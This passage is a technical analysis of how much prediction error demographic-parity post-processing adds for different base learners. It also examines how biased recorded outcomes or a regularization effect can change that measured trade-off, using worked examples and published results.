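The absolute rise in error is smaller for forests than for ridge regression on four data sets and larger on crime. Over the five data sets, the percentage rise averages 28% for ridge regression, 30% for kernel ridge and 32% for forests. This average increases because of crime, where the rises are 24%, 42% and 65%. Without crime, the averages fall from 29% to 27% to 24%, partly because of Genoa, where the rises are 33%, 20% and 14%. The results vary too much across the five data sets to establish a general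 trend in either direction.

Chzhen and colleagues also report that accuracy drops by about 12% on average with forests, which they call "a more powerful estimator". This figure is the average difference between their post-processed forests and forests trained with the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, so it compares two fair methods, as does their 30% for ridge regression on the NLSY. On the crime data, for example, the post-processed forest's MSE is 14% above the reduction-trained forest's and 65% above that of the forest without parity.

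### What better predictions cannot change

A predictor $h$ is calibrated within groups if its predictions are right on average. Among all the applicants in group A whose predicted grade is 3.2, the average recorded grade is 3.2, and the same holds for every other prediction and for group B. Averaging over all the predictions in a group then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s].$$

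The gap between the groups' average predictions is therefore the gap between their average outcomes, whether $h$ is a crude model or an excellent one. Calibration also makes the errors of $h$ uncorrelated with any adjustment that depends only on the prediction and the group. Post-processing by rank is such an adjustment, so with two groups the rise in MSE is exactly

$$p(1-p)\big[(\text{gap in average outcomes})^2+\text{shape part}\big],$$

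where the shape part is whatever remains of $W_2^2$ after removing the squared gap in averages. A better learner can change only the shape part.

Suppose the college's two groups are the same size, with average grades of 3.0 and 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. The college tries three calibrated learners whose predictions are normally distributed in each group. The first uses only the applicant's group and predicts the group's average. The second also uses school grades, which are more informative for group A. The third adds a test score that improves predictions only for group B.

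| Inputs | Standard deviation of predictions, A | Standard deviation, B | KS | MSE without parity | Rise | Percentage rise | MSE with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16% | 0.29 |
| Group, school grades | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 33% | 0.20 |
| Group, school grades, test score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 44% | 0.13 |

School grades widen the difference in shape and the test score removes it, so the absolute rise goes up and then down. It never falls below 0.04, a quarter of the squared gap in averages, and the crudest learner is already at this minimum. The percentage rise nearly triples because the MSE in its denominator falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

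The percentage increase can also fall. If the two groups had the same average grade, parity would raise the second learner's MSE by 0.01, or 7%, and would not raise the third's. A better learner can therefore reduce both the absolute and the percentage increase in error from parity when the groups' average outcomes are close and the weaker learner predicts one group much better than the other.

KS falls at every step of the example, from 1 to 0.38, although the gap in averages stays at 0.4 grade points. Better predictions are more spread out within each group, so the two distributions overlap more. In the 2020 results, the forest started with a lower KS distance than ridge regression on all five data sets, but that alone doesn't show it was the fairer model. In the law-school tests of Generali Lince and colleagues, the starting KS distance was 0.28 for linear regression, 0.21 for a random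 forest and 0.18 for gradient boosting, but W2 was nearly the same for all three, at 0.028, 0.026 and 0.026.

### Why the final error still falls

Post-processing gives everyone at a certain rank the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank. If $h$ is calibrated, this is also the average outcome of the people at that rank, so the fair predictor $g$ is calibrated over the whole population. Its error is then simply

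$$\mathbb{E}(Y-g)^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(g).$$

In the example, grades have a total variance of 0.29, which is 0.25 within groups plus 0.04 between them. The third learner's fair predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4, so its MSE under parity is 0.29 − 0.16 = 0.13. Better learners help because they separate strong applicants from weak ones within each group, and parity preserves that ordering.

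In theory, more information can never make the final error worse. Suppose two learners both predict the true expected grade given their inputs, and the stronger one has all the weaker one's inputs and some others. Any fair rule based on the smaller set of inputs is also available with the larger set, so the best fair rule is at least as accurate with the larger set. The absolute rise can therefore grow by no more than the unconstrained error falls. When the college adds school grades, the unconstrained error falls by 0.10 and the rise grows by 0.01.

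The guarantee does not cover learners with different inputs. A fourth learner might predict every grade in group A exactly, so that its predictions there have a standard deviation of 0.5, while its predictions in group B have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Its MSE without parity is 0.08, lower than the third learner's 0.09. With parity, both have an MSE of 0.13, because the fair predictions of both have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the standard deviation of its predictions in group B were slightly below 0.3, the fourth learner could still be more accurate than the third without parity but would be less accurate with it. An institution choosing between models of similar accuracy should therefore compare them after the adjustment.

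### Miscalibrated learners

When a learner gets the gap between groups wrong, parity appears to raise prediction error by less than it does. If the college's model predicts averages of 2.9 for group A and 2.7 for group B instead of 3.0 and 2.6, each average is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the unconstrained MSE. Parity moves both averages to 2.8, so each is off by 0.2, which adds 0.04. The observed rise is therefore only 0.03. The MSE under parity is the same as for a calibrated model with equally good predictions within groups.

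Exaggerating the gap has the same effect. With predicted averages of 3.1 and 2.5, the unconstrained model again has an extra error of 0.01, and the observed rise is again 0.03. In general, if the predicted gap is $k$ times the true gap, the observed rise is $k(2-k)$ times the rise that comes from the gap in averages. This factor is largest at $k=1$.

Miscalibration may explain why error rises more on the crime data with stronger learners. The rise with ridge regression is 0.008, which is below the minimum of about 0.012 for a calibrated model. A model that reproduced only 42% of the gap in crime rates would show a rise that small. The forest's rise of 0.013 is close to the minimum, so it is more likely that the weaker learners' results understate the effect of parity on error than that using a forest increases it.

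On the NLSY, by contrast, ridge regression's rise of 0.050 is implausibly large. If all three learners were calibrated, they would share the part of the rise that comes from the gap in averages, and this part could not exceed the forest's total of 0.015. At least 0.035 of ridge regression's rise would then have to come from the shape of its predictions. Even if the groups were of equal size, their standard deviations would have to differ by about 0.37 on a grade scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation for Genoa gives a difference of 1.5 grade points, as large as ridge regression's root mean squared error. Neither difference is believable, so the large falls in the absolute rise on these data sets must come mainly from some fault in the fitted ridge models or in the procedure. They are poor evidence that forests reduce the error that parity adds.

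### Learners that may not use the group

The best predictor without the protected attribute is calibrated over the whole population but not necessarily within each group, so the gap between the groups' average predictions can change as the learner improves. If the files look alike in both groups, as in Zhao's Gaussian example, a model without that attribute satisfies parity automatically, but missing a constant gap of 0.4 grade points between them adds 0.04 to its MSE. If the college adds a feature that reveals the group exactly, the model reproduces the full gap. Its unconstrained error falls by 0.04, and imposing parity raises it by 0.04 again.

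A stronger unaware learner can show a larger rise in error under demographic parity simply because it makes better use of proxies for the group. The college's final error is the same, so it doesn't benefit from the extra accuracy.

Generali Lince and colleagues' tests on the crime data come close to this pattern. Always predicting the average crime rate gives an MSE of 0.055 there, which makes it possible to express each result as a share of explained variance:

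| Base learner | MSE without parity | Variance explained | MSE with parity, unaware | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.022 | 60% | 0.045 | 18% |
| Random forest | 0.020 | 64% | 0.045 | 18% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.021 | 62% | 0.041 | 25% |

The forest's small advantage over linear regression disappeared under parity. Gradient boosting kept some advantage, but this is uncertain given the standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.003. When the adjustment could use the group, the forest and gradient boosting both explained 33% of the variance. The linear model did worse in this test. But if the main comparison estimates its error better, the choice of learner made almost no difference under parity on these data.

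W2 before the adjustment was also similar for all three learners, at 0.31, 0.28 and 0.30. The stronger learners had not brought the groups' predictions much closer together, so there was little reason to expect the absolute rise in error to shrink.

A poor fairness algorithm can remove all the benefit of a good base learner. FRAPPÉ, the method based on gradient descent, had an MSE of 0.055 or 0.056 on the crime data with every base learner, no better than predicting the same crime rate everywhere.

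On the law-school and Adult data, the differences are too small to compare learners. For law school, both the forest and gradient boosting have an MSE of 0.008 before and after the aware adjustment. Generali Lince and colleagues explain this by noting that the rise can't exceed $W_2^2$, about 0.0009. Because 84.6% of the students are White, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.13 and the expected rise is nearer 0.0001, about 1% of the MSE for any of the three learners. The unchanged figures don't prove, as Generali Lince and colleagues claim, that their method adds the least possible error, because a rise of several percent could be lost when the MSE is rounded to 0.008.

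### How much the tuning and the data distort the comparison

Chzhen and colleagues chose each learner's settings by accepting up to 10% more error for a lower KS distance. This left more room to give up accuracy with ridge regression than with the forest, because the ridge penalty could range from about 0.00003 to 1,000, while the forest had only three options for how many features each tree considers at a split. Heavy penalties also tend to make a model badly calibrated.

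A 10% error in either MSE would change these percentages considerably. With such an error, the forest's 14% rise on Genoa could be anywhere from 3% to 25%, and its 65% rise on crime could be anywhere from 50% to 82%. The rises of 18%, 16% and 16% for the Portuguese pupils are effectively the same.

The learners also ended at different distances from parity. On the crime data, ridge regression kept 22% of its starting KS distance, compared with 18% for the forest. If W2 shrank in the same proportion as KS, the square law for approximate parity gives a rough correction. It increases the average rise in error to 38% for ridge regression, 39% for kernel ridge and 44% for forests. The correction is probably too large, because some of the remaining KS distance is due to chance, but it leaves the learners in the same order.

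It is also not obvious in advance which learner is stronger. For example, Agarwal and colleagues' boosted trees (XGBoost) overfitted heavily on training sets of about 1,000 records. An overfitted model is also miscalibrated, because its highest predictions on new records are too high and its lowest too low. Generali Lince and colleagues limited overfitting on the crime data by using small trees, with a depth of at most three for boosting and at least 20 records per leaf in the forest.

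*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found that no learner was consistently the most accurate in classification either. In its five evaluations that report accuracy, gradient boosting was the most accurate three times, logistic regression twice, and the random forest never. On one version of the law-school data, for instance, logistic regression reached 91.3% accuracy and gradient boosting 91.0%.

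The clearest evidence on learner quality comes from an experiment by Generali Lince and colleagues, who kept the learner fixed but added random noise to its predictions on three data sets, then imposed exact parity without using the group. As the noise grew, the MSE under parity rose while W2 stayed near zero. When they added the noise to the estimated group probabilities instead, the MSE barely changed but the disparity returned. A better outcome model therefore lowers the final error, and for an unaware method, a better group model brings the predictions closer to parity.

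They also varied the number of training records. With 100 communities and 128 features, the trade-off on the crime data was very poor, but with 500 communities it was close to the result with all 1,587. More data of the same kind would probably not reduce the added prediction error on the crime data by much.

### Gradient boosting with parity built in

Post-processing leaves the base learner as it is, so a strong learner might do better if it could take parity into account during training. Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, tested this with LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. Shilova and colleagues add $\lambda W_2^2$ to the loss that the trees minimize. For a prediction $z$ in group A, the gradient of $W_2^2$ is

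$$\frac{2}{n_A}\big(z-T(z)\big),$$

where $n_A$ is the size of the group and $T(z)$ is the prediction at the same rank in group B. Each new tree therefore moves predictions towards the recorded outcomes and also towards their counterparts in the other group. Records in the same leaf have tied predictions, which makes the matching ambiguous, so the method uses a one-sided derivative at ties. The finished model does not need the group to make a prediction.

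On the crime data, split according to whether at least 23% of a community's residents are Black, they measured the mean absolute error instead of the MSE:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Rise | KS | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM without parity | 0.090 | | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Parity built into training | 0.133 | 48% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Post-processing to the barycenter | 0.140 | 56% | 0.06 | 0.01 |

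These increases would be larger in squared error. If every error grew by 48%, the MSE would rise by 118%. A modern boosting method still loses a lot of accuracy under parity on these data, as the gap in average crime rates would suggest.

Shilova and colleagues argue that post-processing is generally worse than adapting the model during training. Their result supports this only weakly, because the difference of 0.007 is smaller than either standard deviation (0.012 and 0.008) and the method with the lower error stayed further from parity. More notably, their model achieved this without using the group at prediction time, whereas post-processing needs it. For squared error, Fukuchi proved that post-processing a learner that is optimal for ordinary regression reaches the best possible rate. This includes deep networks wherever they are optimal. In-training methods could still improve the constants,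 or help when the base learner is far from optimal.

### Neural networks and tabular foundation models

The best evidence on neural networks concerns mean parity. The networks that Petrulionyte and colleagues trained on the crime data had no clear advantage over a penalized linear model. The networks had fewer labelled communities to learn from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learner, but it gives no sign that a more flexible learner reduces the error that parity adds. Zhao trained a small network on the law-school records but did not compare it with another learner.

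Tabular foundation models are the newest candidates for a stronger base learner. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes the best-known one, TabPFN, as a transformer trained once on millions of synthetic tables generated from causal models. To predict on a new data set, TabPFN takes the training records as part of its input, as a language model takes examples in a prompt, so the user doesn't have to fit a model from scratch.

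Studies of fairness with these models have mostly tested classification. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT under several fairness interventions and found that TabPFN generally had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds fairness into the foundation model itself. Averaged over 12 tasks, its mildest version reduced the demographic-parity gap by 46% compared with TabPFN v2.5 and was 5.0% less accurate, while its strictest version reduced the gap by 89% and was 10.7% less accurate.

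The mildest fair version was 3.5% less accurate than XGBoost and 4.0% less accurate than logistic regression, which implies that TabPFN was only 1% to 2% more accurate than either. The fair version reduced the parity gap by 48% relative to XGBoost and by 47.5% relative to logistic regression, almost the same as relative to TabPFN. The three unconstrained models must therefore have had nearly equal gaps, so TabPFN's higher accuracy did not bring it closer to parity.

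Classification accuracy can't be converted into MSE, but the calibration argument gives a prediction for regression. A well-calibrated foundation model that uses the protected attribute would face the same minimum rise in MSE as ridge regression or a forest. If it predicted much better than those models, its percentage rise would probably be higher and its final error lower.

### What carries over from classification

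The largest comparison of base learners under fairness constraints is also about classification. Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two errors that distorted earlier comparisons of fair methods. Some compared methods built on different unconstrained models, so a method could win because it had a better base learner. Others compared methods that relaxed the fairness constraint by different amounts. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both with "unprocessing", which roughly reverses post-processing, so that methods with different base models and levels of relaxation can be compared directly.

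*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* found that, across six data sets, 11 tasks and more than 11,000 trained models, post-processing the single most accurate model could always achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

Both errors also occur in regression research, as shown by the conflicting rises in prediction error for linear models on the crime data and the unequal KS distances of the fair methods. The practical advice also seems to carry over. Fukuchi's theorem supports it for large samples, and in the 2020 tests the most accurate learner without parity was also the most accurate with it on all five data sets. The fourth learner shows that exceptions can occur when two models are almost equally accurate.

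However, Cruz and Hardt studied parity of error rates, which requires a classifier to make mistakes equally often in each group. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes and so meets that requirement, which means the conflict with accuracy can disappear as learners improve. The conflict remains under demographic parity, because a perfect predictor reproduces the whole gap between groups in recorded outcomes. If the college could predict every grade exactly, its MSE would be zero without parity and at least 0.04 with it.

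## When the recorded outcomes are themselves biased

All the errors above are measured against recorded outcomes. A crime rate counts the crimes that people report and the police record, and a grade depends on who marks the work. If the recording process treats groups differently, the data have label bias. The measured increase in error from parity may then be too large or too small, and parity may even reduce error against the true outcomes.

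In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argue that researchers are inconsistent when they cite biased records as a reason to impose a fairness constraint and then score the constrained model on the same records. This scoring counts corrections of the bias as errors.

### A college that records one group's grades too low

In the earlier college example, with two equal groups and eight predictions, group A's grades might be recorded correctly while every grade in group B is recorded $b$ points too low. The regression function $f^*$ learned from these records would then be right for A and $b$ points too low for everyone in B.

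Write $g$ for the optimal fair predictor computed from the records, $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the group shares, and $G$ for the gap in average recorded grades. Against the true grades, the squared error of $g$ in group B contains

$$(g-f^*-b)^2=(g-f^*)^2-2b\,(g-f^*)+b^2 .$$

The last term was there before parity. The first is the usual squared change in the prediction. The middle term is the benefit of moving B's predictions towards the truth, and since parity raises them by $p_AG$ on average, it comes to $-2bp_AG$. Adding group A, where only the squared change matters, the true MSE changes by

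$$p_Ap_B\,\big(W_2^2-2bG\big).$$

Parity raises error against the recorded grades by $p_Ap_BW_2^2$, as before. It therefore lowers true error when $b$ is larger than $W_2^2/(2G)$. If the groups' predictions differ only in their averages, parity lowers true error only when recording error accounts for more than half of the recorded gap.

For the college, $W_2^2$ is 0.18 and $G$ is 0.4, so the break-even point is 0.225 grade points. The table leaves out the noise, which parity does not affect:

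| $b$ | True gap in averages | Rise in recorded MSE | True error without parity | True error with parity | Change in true MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.070 | +0.065 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | +0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 | +0.025 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.025 | +0.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.030 | −0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.045 | −0.035 |

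The recorded rise in error is the same in every row because the records are the same. In the first row, the college has recorded group B's grades too high, perhaps through lenient marking, and parity raises the error against true grades by more than the recorded rise. Biased records can therefore make the rise look smaller or larger than it is.

In the last row, the groups' true averages are equal, yet an error of 0.045 remains under parity. Only 0.005 of it comes from the remaining difference in shape. The other 0.04 arises because the optimal fair predictor keeps the average of the recorded grades, which is 0.2 too low over the whole population. Parity removes the difference between the groups by spreading B's recording error over everyone. Group B's error falls from 0.16 to 0.045, and group A's rises from zero to 0.045.

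The effect of shifting every prediction by the same amount depends on how the predictions are used. If every prediction were 0.2 higher, a college that admits the top fifth of applicants would select the same people, but a college that admits everyone with a prediction above 3.1 would admit more.

If the college knew that only B's grades were wrong, it could leave A's distribution alone and raise B's to match it. This adds 0.09 to the MSE measured against the records, twice as much as the barycenter adds, but leaves an error of 0.01 against the true grades. Ranking fair methods by their error on biased records can therefore place a method that is more accurate on the true grades below one that is less accurate.

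The barycenter does better when the group with the faulty records is small. If the bias explains the whole gap and the distributions otherwise match, parity removes a share $p_A$ of the true error that the bias causes. This share is half when the groups are the same size and 90% when group B is a tenth of the population.

On the crime data, the gap in average recorded rates is 0.22. Assuming a constant recording error, parity would lower prediction error against the true rates only if differences in reporting and policing accounted for at least 0.11 of that gap. The bias could also run in either direction, because heavier policing raises a community's recorded crime while distrust of the police lowers it.

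### Group-dependent bias in other regression models

Chzhen and Schreuder's linear model, which they call regression with "systematic group-dependent bias", comes close to this example because each group has its own intercept. But they treat the intercepts as part of the correct prediction, so removing the bias counts as a loss. In the earlier case of three groups with intercepts of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, parity raised the MSE by 0.036. If the intercepts differed only because of recording error, parity would lower the MSE against the true outcomes by the same amount.

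A model that is not allowed to use the protected attribute passes on only part of the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) studies a score trained on biased evaluations of applications, where the bias is an added amount that depends only on gender. It compares the scores of male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. The part of the difference that comes from the biased evaluations depends on how much they favoured one gender and how strongly the application reveals gender to the model.

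In the two-school example, with groups of equal size, 27% of students from the first school and 78% from the second belong to group B. If B's grades are recorded 0.4 too low, an unaware model's predictions are 0.11 too low for everyone at the first school and 0.31 too low for everyone at the second. Group A students at the second school are therefore underpredicted as much as their classmates in B, although their own grades were recorded correctly. The same paper adds that a model can show a group bias even when it learns from unbiased records, so cleaning the records would not always be enough.

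### Simulations in which the fairer classifier is more accurate

Three papers from 2019 are the usual sources for the claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy. All three study yes-or-no classification, and two mainly study a criterion other than demographic parity.

Wick and colleagues use demographic parity, in the form of equal selection rates. They needed true labels to score against, so they used simulated data. One dataset was entirely artificial. For the other, they took the COMPAS records on reoffending, treated the recorded labels as true, and then corrupted them in a way that depended on group. Their main assumption, which they call "we're all equal", is that true labels are independent of the protected attribute. COMPAS violates this assumption, so they also made a subsample that satisfies it.

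They compared ordinary classifiers with three fair ones over ten runs, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate when scored on the corrupted labels, but they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier when scored on the true labels, and their lead grew with the amount of label bias. On the COMPAS data that violate the assumption, fairness lowered true accuracy when label bias was low and raised it only once label bias was large. The college's table shows the same pattern, with parity starting to help at 0.225.

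A further experiment kept label bias at 20% and removed positive examples of the protected group from the training data. Two of the fair classifiers overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, because they had enforced parity on an unrepresentative sample. The third avoided this by enforcing parity on separate unlabelled data. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that all the experiments were synthetic and that this method assumes the unlabelled data are fair. The conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the meta-reviewer found the experimental validation lacking.

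The objection about synthetic data seems weaker than it sounds, since scoring a model on true labels requires having them. The independence assumption matters more. It makes a gain from parity possible but doesn't guarantee one, because a random classifier is also fair.

### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a stronger result for equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in each group. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share $p$ of both groups and makes random errors at the same rate $\eta$ in both, so the groups are equally qualified overall. They justify assuming equal qualification with cases such as alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups although offending rates are similar.

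Only the data on the disadvantaged group B are biased. Some of its records are missing, at different rates for qualified and unqualified people, and each remaining qualified person is mislabelled as unqualified with probability $\nu$. With unlimited data, the most accurate classifier on the biased records that satisfies equal opportunity is also the best classifier for the true population, if B is not too large and the label noise rate $\eta$ is not too high. If B is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below a quarter, this holds for any amount of bias, as long as some qualified people in B are still recorded as qualified.

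Equal opportunity works here because the bias affects qualified people at random. Among those still labelled as qualified, the best classifier accepts the same share as before, so it still satisfies the constraint. Without the constraint, a learner might reject all of group B, but under equal opportunity it would also have to reject all of group A, which would add too much error.

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity fails in their models. In their example of missing records, the best classifier accepts half of each group, but half of group B's qualified people are missing from the data. The classifier then accepts half of the A records but only a third of the remaining B records, so requiring parity on this data would exclude it.

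Their conclusion looks too pessimistic for mislabelled records. Changing a label does not change who is in the data, so the best classifier still accepts the same share of each group. Suppose that B is a quarter of the population, half of each group is qualified, the features reveal exactly who is qualified, and 60% of B's qualified people are labelled unqualified. An unconstrained learner rejects everyone in B and so misclassifies 12.5% of the population. Under parity, it could reject all of B only by also rejecting all of A, which would produce an error of 42.5% on the biased records. Accepting exactly the qualified people produces an error of 7.5% on those records, so the learner does that and makes no true errors.

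*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier. When mislabelling is the only bias and there is no noise, one condition reduces to $2r\nu<1$, where $r$ is B's share, and always holds if B is a minority. The conditions also imply that parity recovers the best classifier in Blum and Stangl's example with missing records, which cannot be right if the learner checks parity on the biased data. The conditions are therefore safer to rely on when mislabelling is the only bias.

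Exact recovery is possible in classification partly because a classifier only has to put each person on the right side of a cut-off, so moderately wrong probabilities can still give perfect decisions. Regression lacks this tolerance because squared error counts every remaining error in the predictions, including the 0.2 by which the college's fair predictions are too low.

### Ideal populations without a trade-off

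Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, also focus on equal opportunity but assume the labels are correct and the bias is in the features, which separate qualified from unqualified people less well in the disadvantaged group. They prove that when a fair classifier is suboptimal on the given data, there are always "ideal" distributions on which it is both fair and as accurate as possible.

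In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4, so the best cut-off is 2. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the best cut-off is 2.5. Equal opportunity requires a cut-off of 2 in this group too. If half of the group is qualified, that raises the group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. But if its unqualified members also averaged 0, a cut-off of 2 would be best and the group's error would be 2.3%.

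This result shows only that the ideal distributions exist. It doesn't show that any real population looks like one of them, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they are not unique without further assumptions. The equivalent result in regression is almost trivial, because any fair predictor has no error in an imagined world where its predictions are the true outcomes. The same is true of any unfair predictor, so this argument gives no reason to choose one over the other.

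All of this is consistent with the lower bounds on the error of a fair predictor. Zhao notes that the positive results depend on assumptions about how the data became biased that the lower bound does not require. The bound holds for whichever outcomes an analyst uses to measure error. If true grades are distributed equally across groups but recorded grades are not, the bound is zero for error on true grades and positive for error on recorded grades.

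### Why the size of the bias is hard to know

In the college example, no analysis of the records could reveal $b$, because a real gap of 0.4 and a real gap of 0.2 recorded as 0.4 produce identical data. The trade-off on the crime data, which Agarwal and colleagues treat as a reason to check data quality, would likewise be the same size whether or not the recorded gap was real.

The usual checks do not reveal bias in the recorded outcomes. In simulations reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model stayed well calibrated against the biased labels however large the bias became, but its calibration against the true labels steadily worsened. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) say that detecting label bias typically requires clean labels, which are rarely available. They instead look for training labels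 that disagree with a model's confident predictions. This method can reduce disparities, but only if the user correctly identifies which group has the cleaner labels.

Some methods replace the missing evidence with an assumption. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) reconstructs the true labels by assuming that they satisfy a chosen fairness constraint, such as demographic parity, and then reweights the records to match. If the assumption is wrong, the reconstructed labels are wrong too, and a good score on them is little evidence that the model is accurate. *How to be fair?* (2024) examines whether a given data set could have come from a fair world through label or selection bias. A positive answer would not show that it did.

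Parity also cannot repair bias that falls unevenly within a group. Suppose half of group B has grades recorded 0.8 too low, the other half has correct grades, and the model can tell the halves apart. The average bias is still 0.4. But post-processing by rank keeps the order within the group, even where the bias has made that order wrong. Adding a constant 0.4 for everyone in B would still leave the first half 0.4 too low and put the second half 0.4 too high.

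A real difference between groups can result from injustice. If group B attended worse schools and learned less, its lower grades may be recorded perfectly, and parity then raises error against the true grades by as much as it raises error against the recorded ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates such historical bias separately from measurement error. Parity lowered accuracy slightly when the historical bias entered through one feature and considerably when it entered through another. An institution may still want parity, but for reasons other than better prediction.

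### Constraints that act as regularization

A fairness constraint can also lower test error when the records are accurate. A model trained on few records partly fits noise, and restricting the model, as regularization does, can reduce the resulting error. Wick and colleagues credit this idea to Berk and colleagues, but that seems to be a misreading. Berk and colleagues say that complexity penalties are meant to improve prediction, while fairness penalties serve a separate goal.

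The idea is sound all the same. Suppose the college has accurate records of $n$ students and estimates the gap between its groups from them. If grades vary around the model's predictions with variance $\sigma^2$, the error in the estimated gap adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the MSE. Removing the gap avoids this error but adds $p_Ap_Bd^2$, where $d$ is the true gap. Removing it therefore helps on average when

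$$n<\frac{\sigma^2}{p_Ap_B\,d^2}.$$

With a variance of 0.2 and equal groups, this requires fewer than five students if the true gap is 0.4, and fewer than 500 if it is 0.04. The benefit is plausible for small gaps and small samples, but it cannot offset much of the rise in error on data like the crime records, where the gap is large. More flexible models have more noise to remove, so a penalty during training can help them more than this formula implies.

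Zhao's law-school network may be an example. Its error fell at a moderate penalty, and training it with the cap on its weights but no penalty would show whether the cap alone explains the drop.

In general, four comparisons would separate regularization from the correction of biased records:

| Comparison | If parity corrects label bias | If parity acts as regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded outcomes | Rises | Falls |
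| Error on cleaner outcomes | Falls | Falls |
| Many more training records of the same kind | Gain on cleaner outcomes remains | Gain disappears |
| Parity between randomly assigned groups | No gain | Some gain remains |

In the many cases covered by the top row, training and test records share the same bias, so imposing demographic parity cannot reduce a perfectly estimated model's error on the recorded outcomes. If ordinary test error does fall, that is evidence of regularization or a badly fitted model, not of corrected records.

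The second row requires outcomes from another source, such as surveys of crime victims or exams marked anonymously. A modest sample may be enough. If the college blindly regrades the work of 200 students from each group, and the differences between new and old grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, it can estimate $b$ with a standard error of 0.03. That is precise enough to distinguish a bias of 0.3, at which parity lowers true error, from a bias of 0.1, at which parity raises it.
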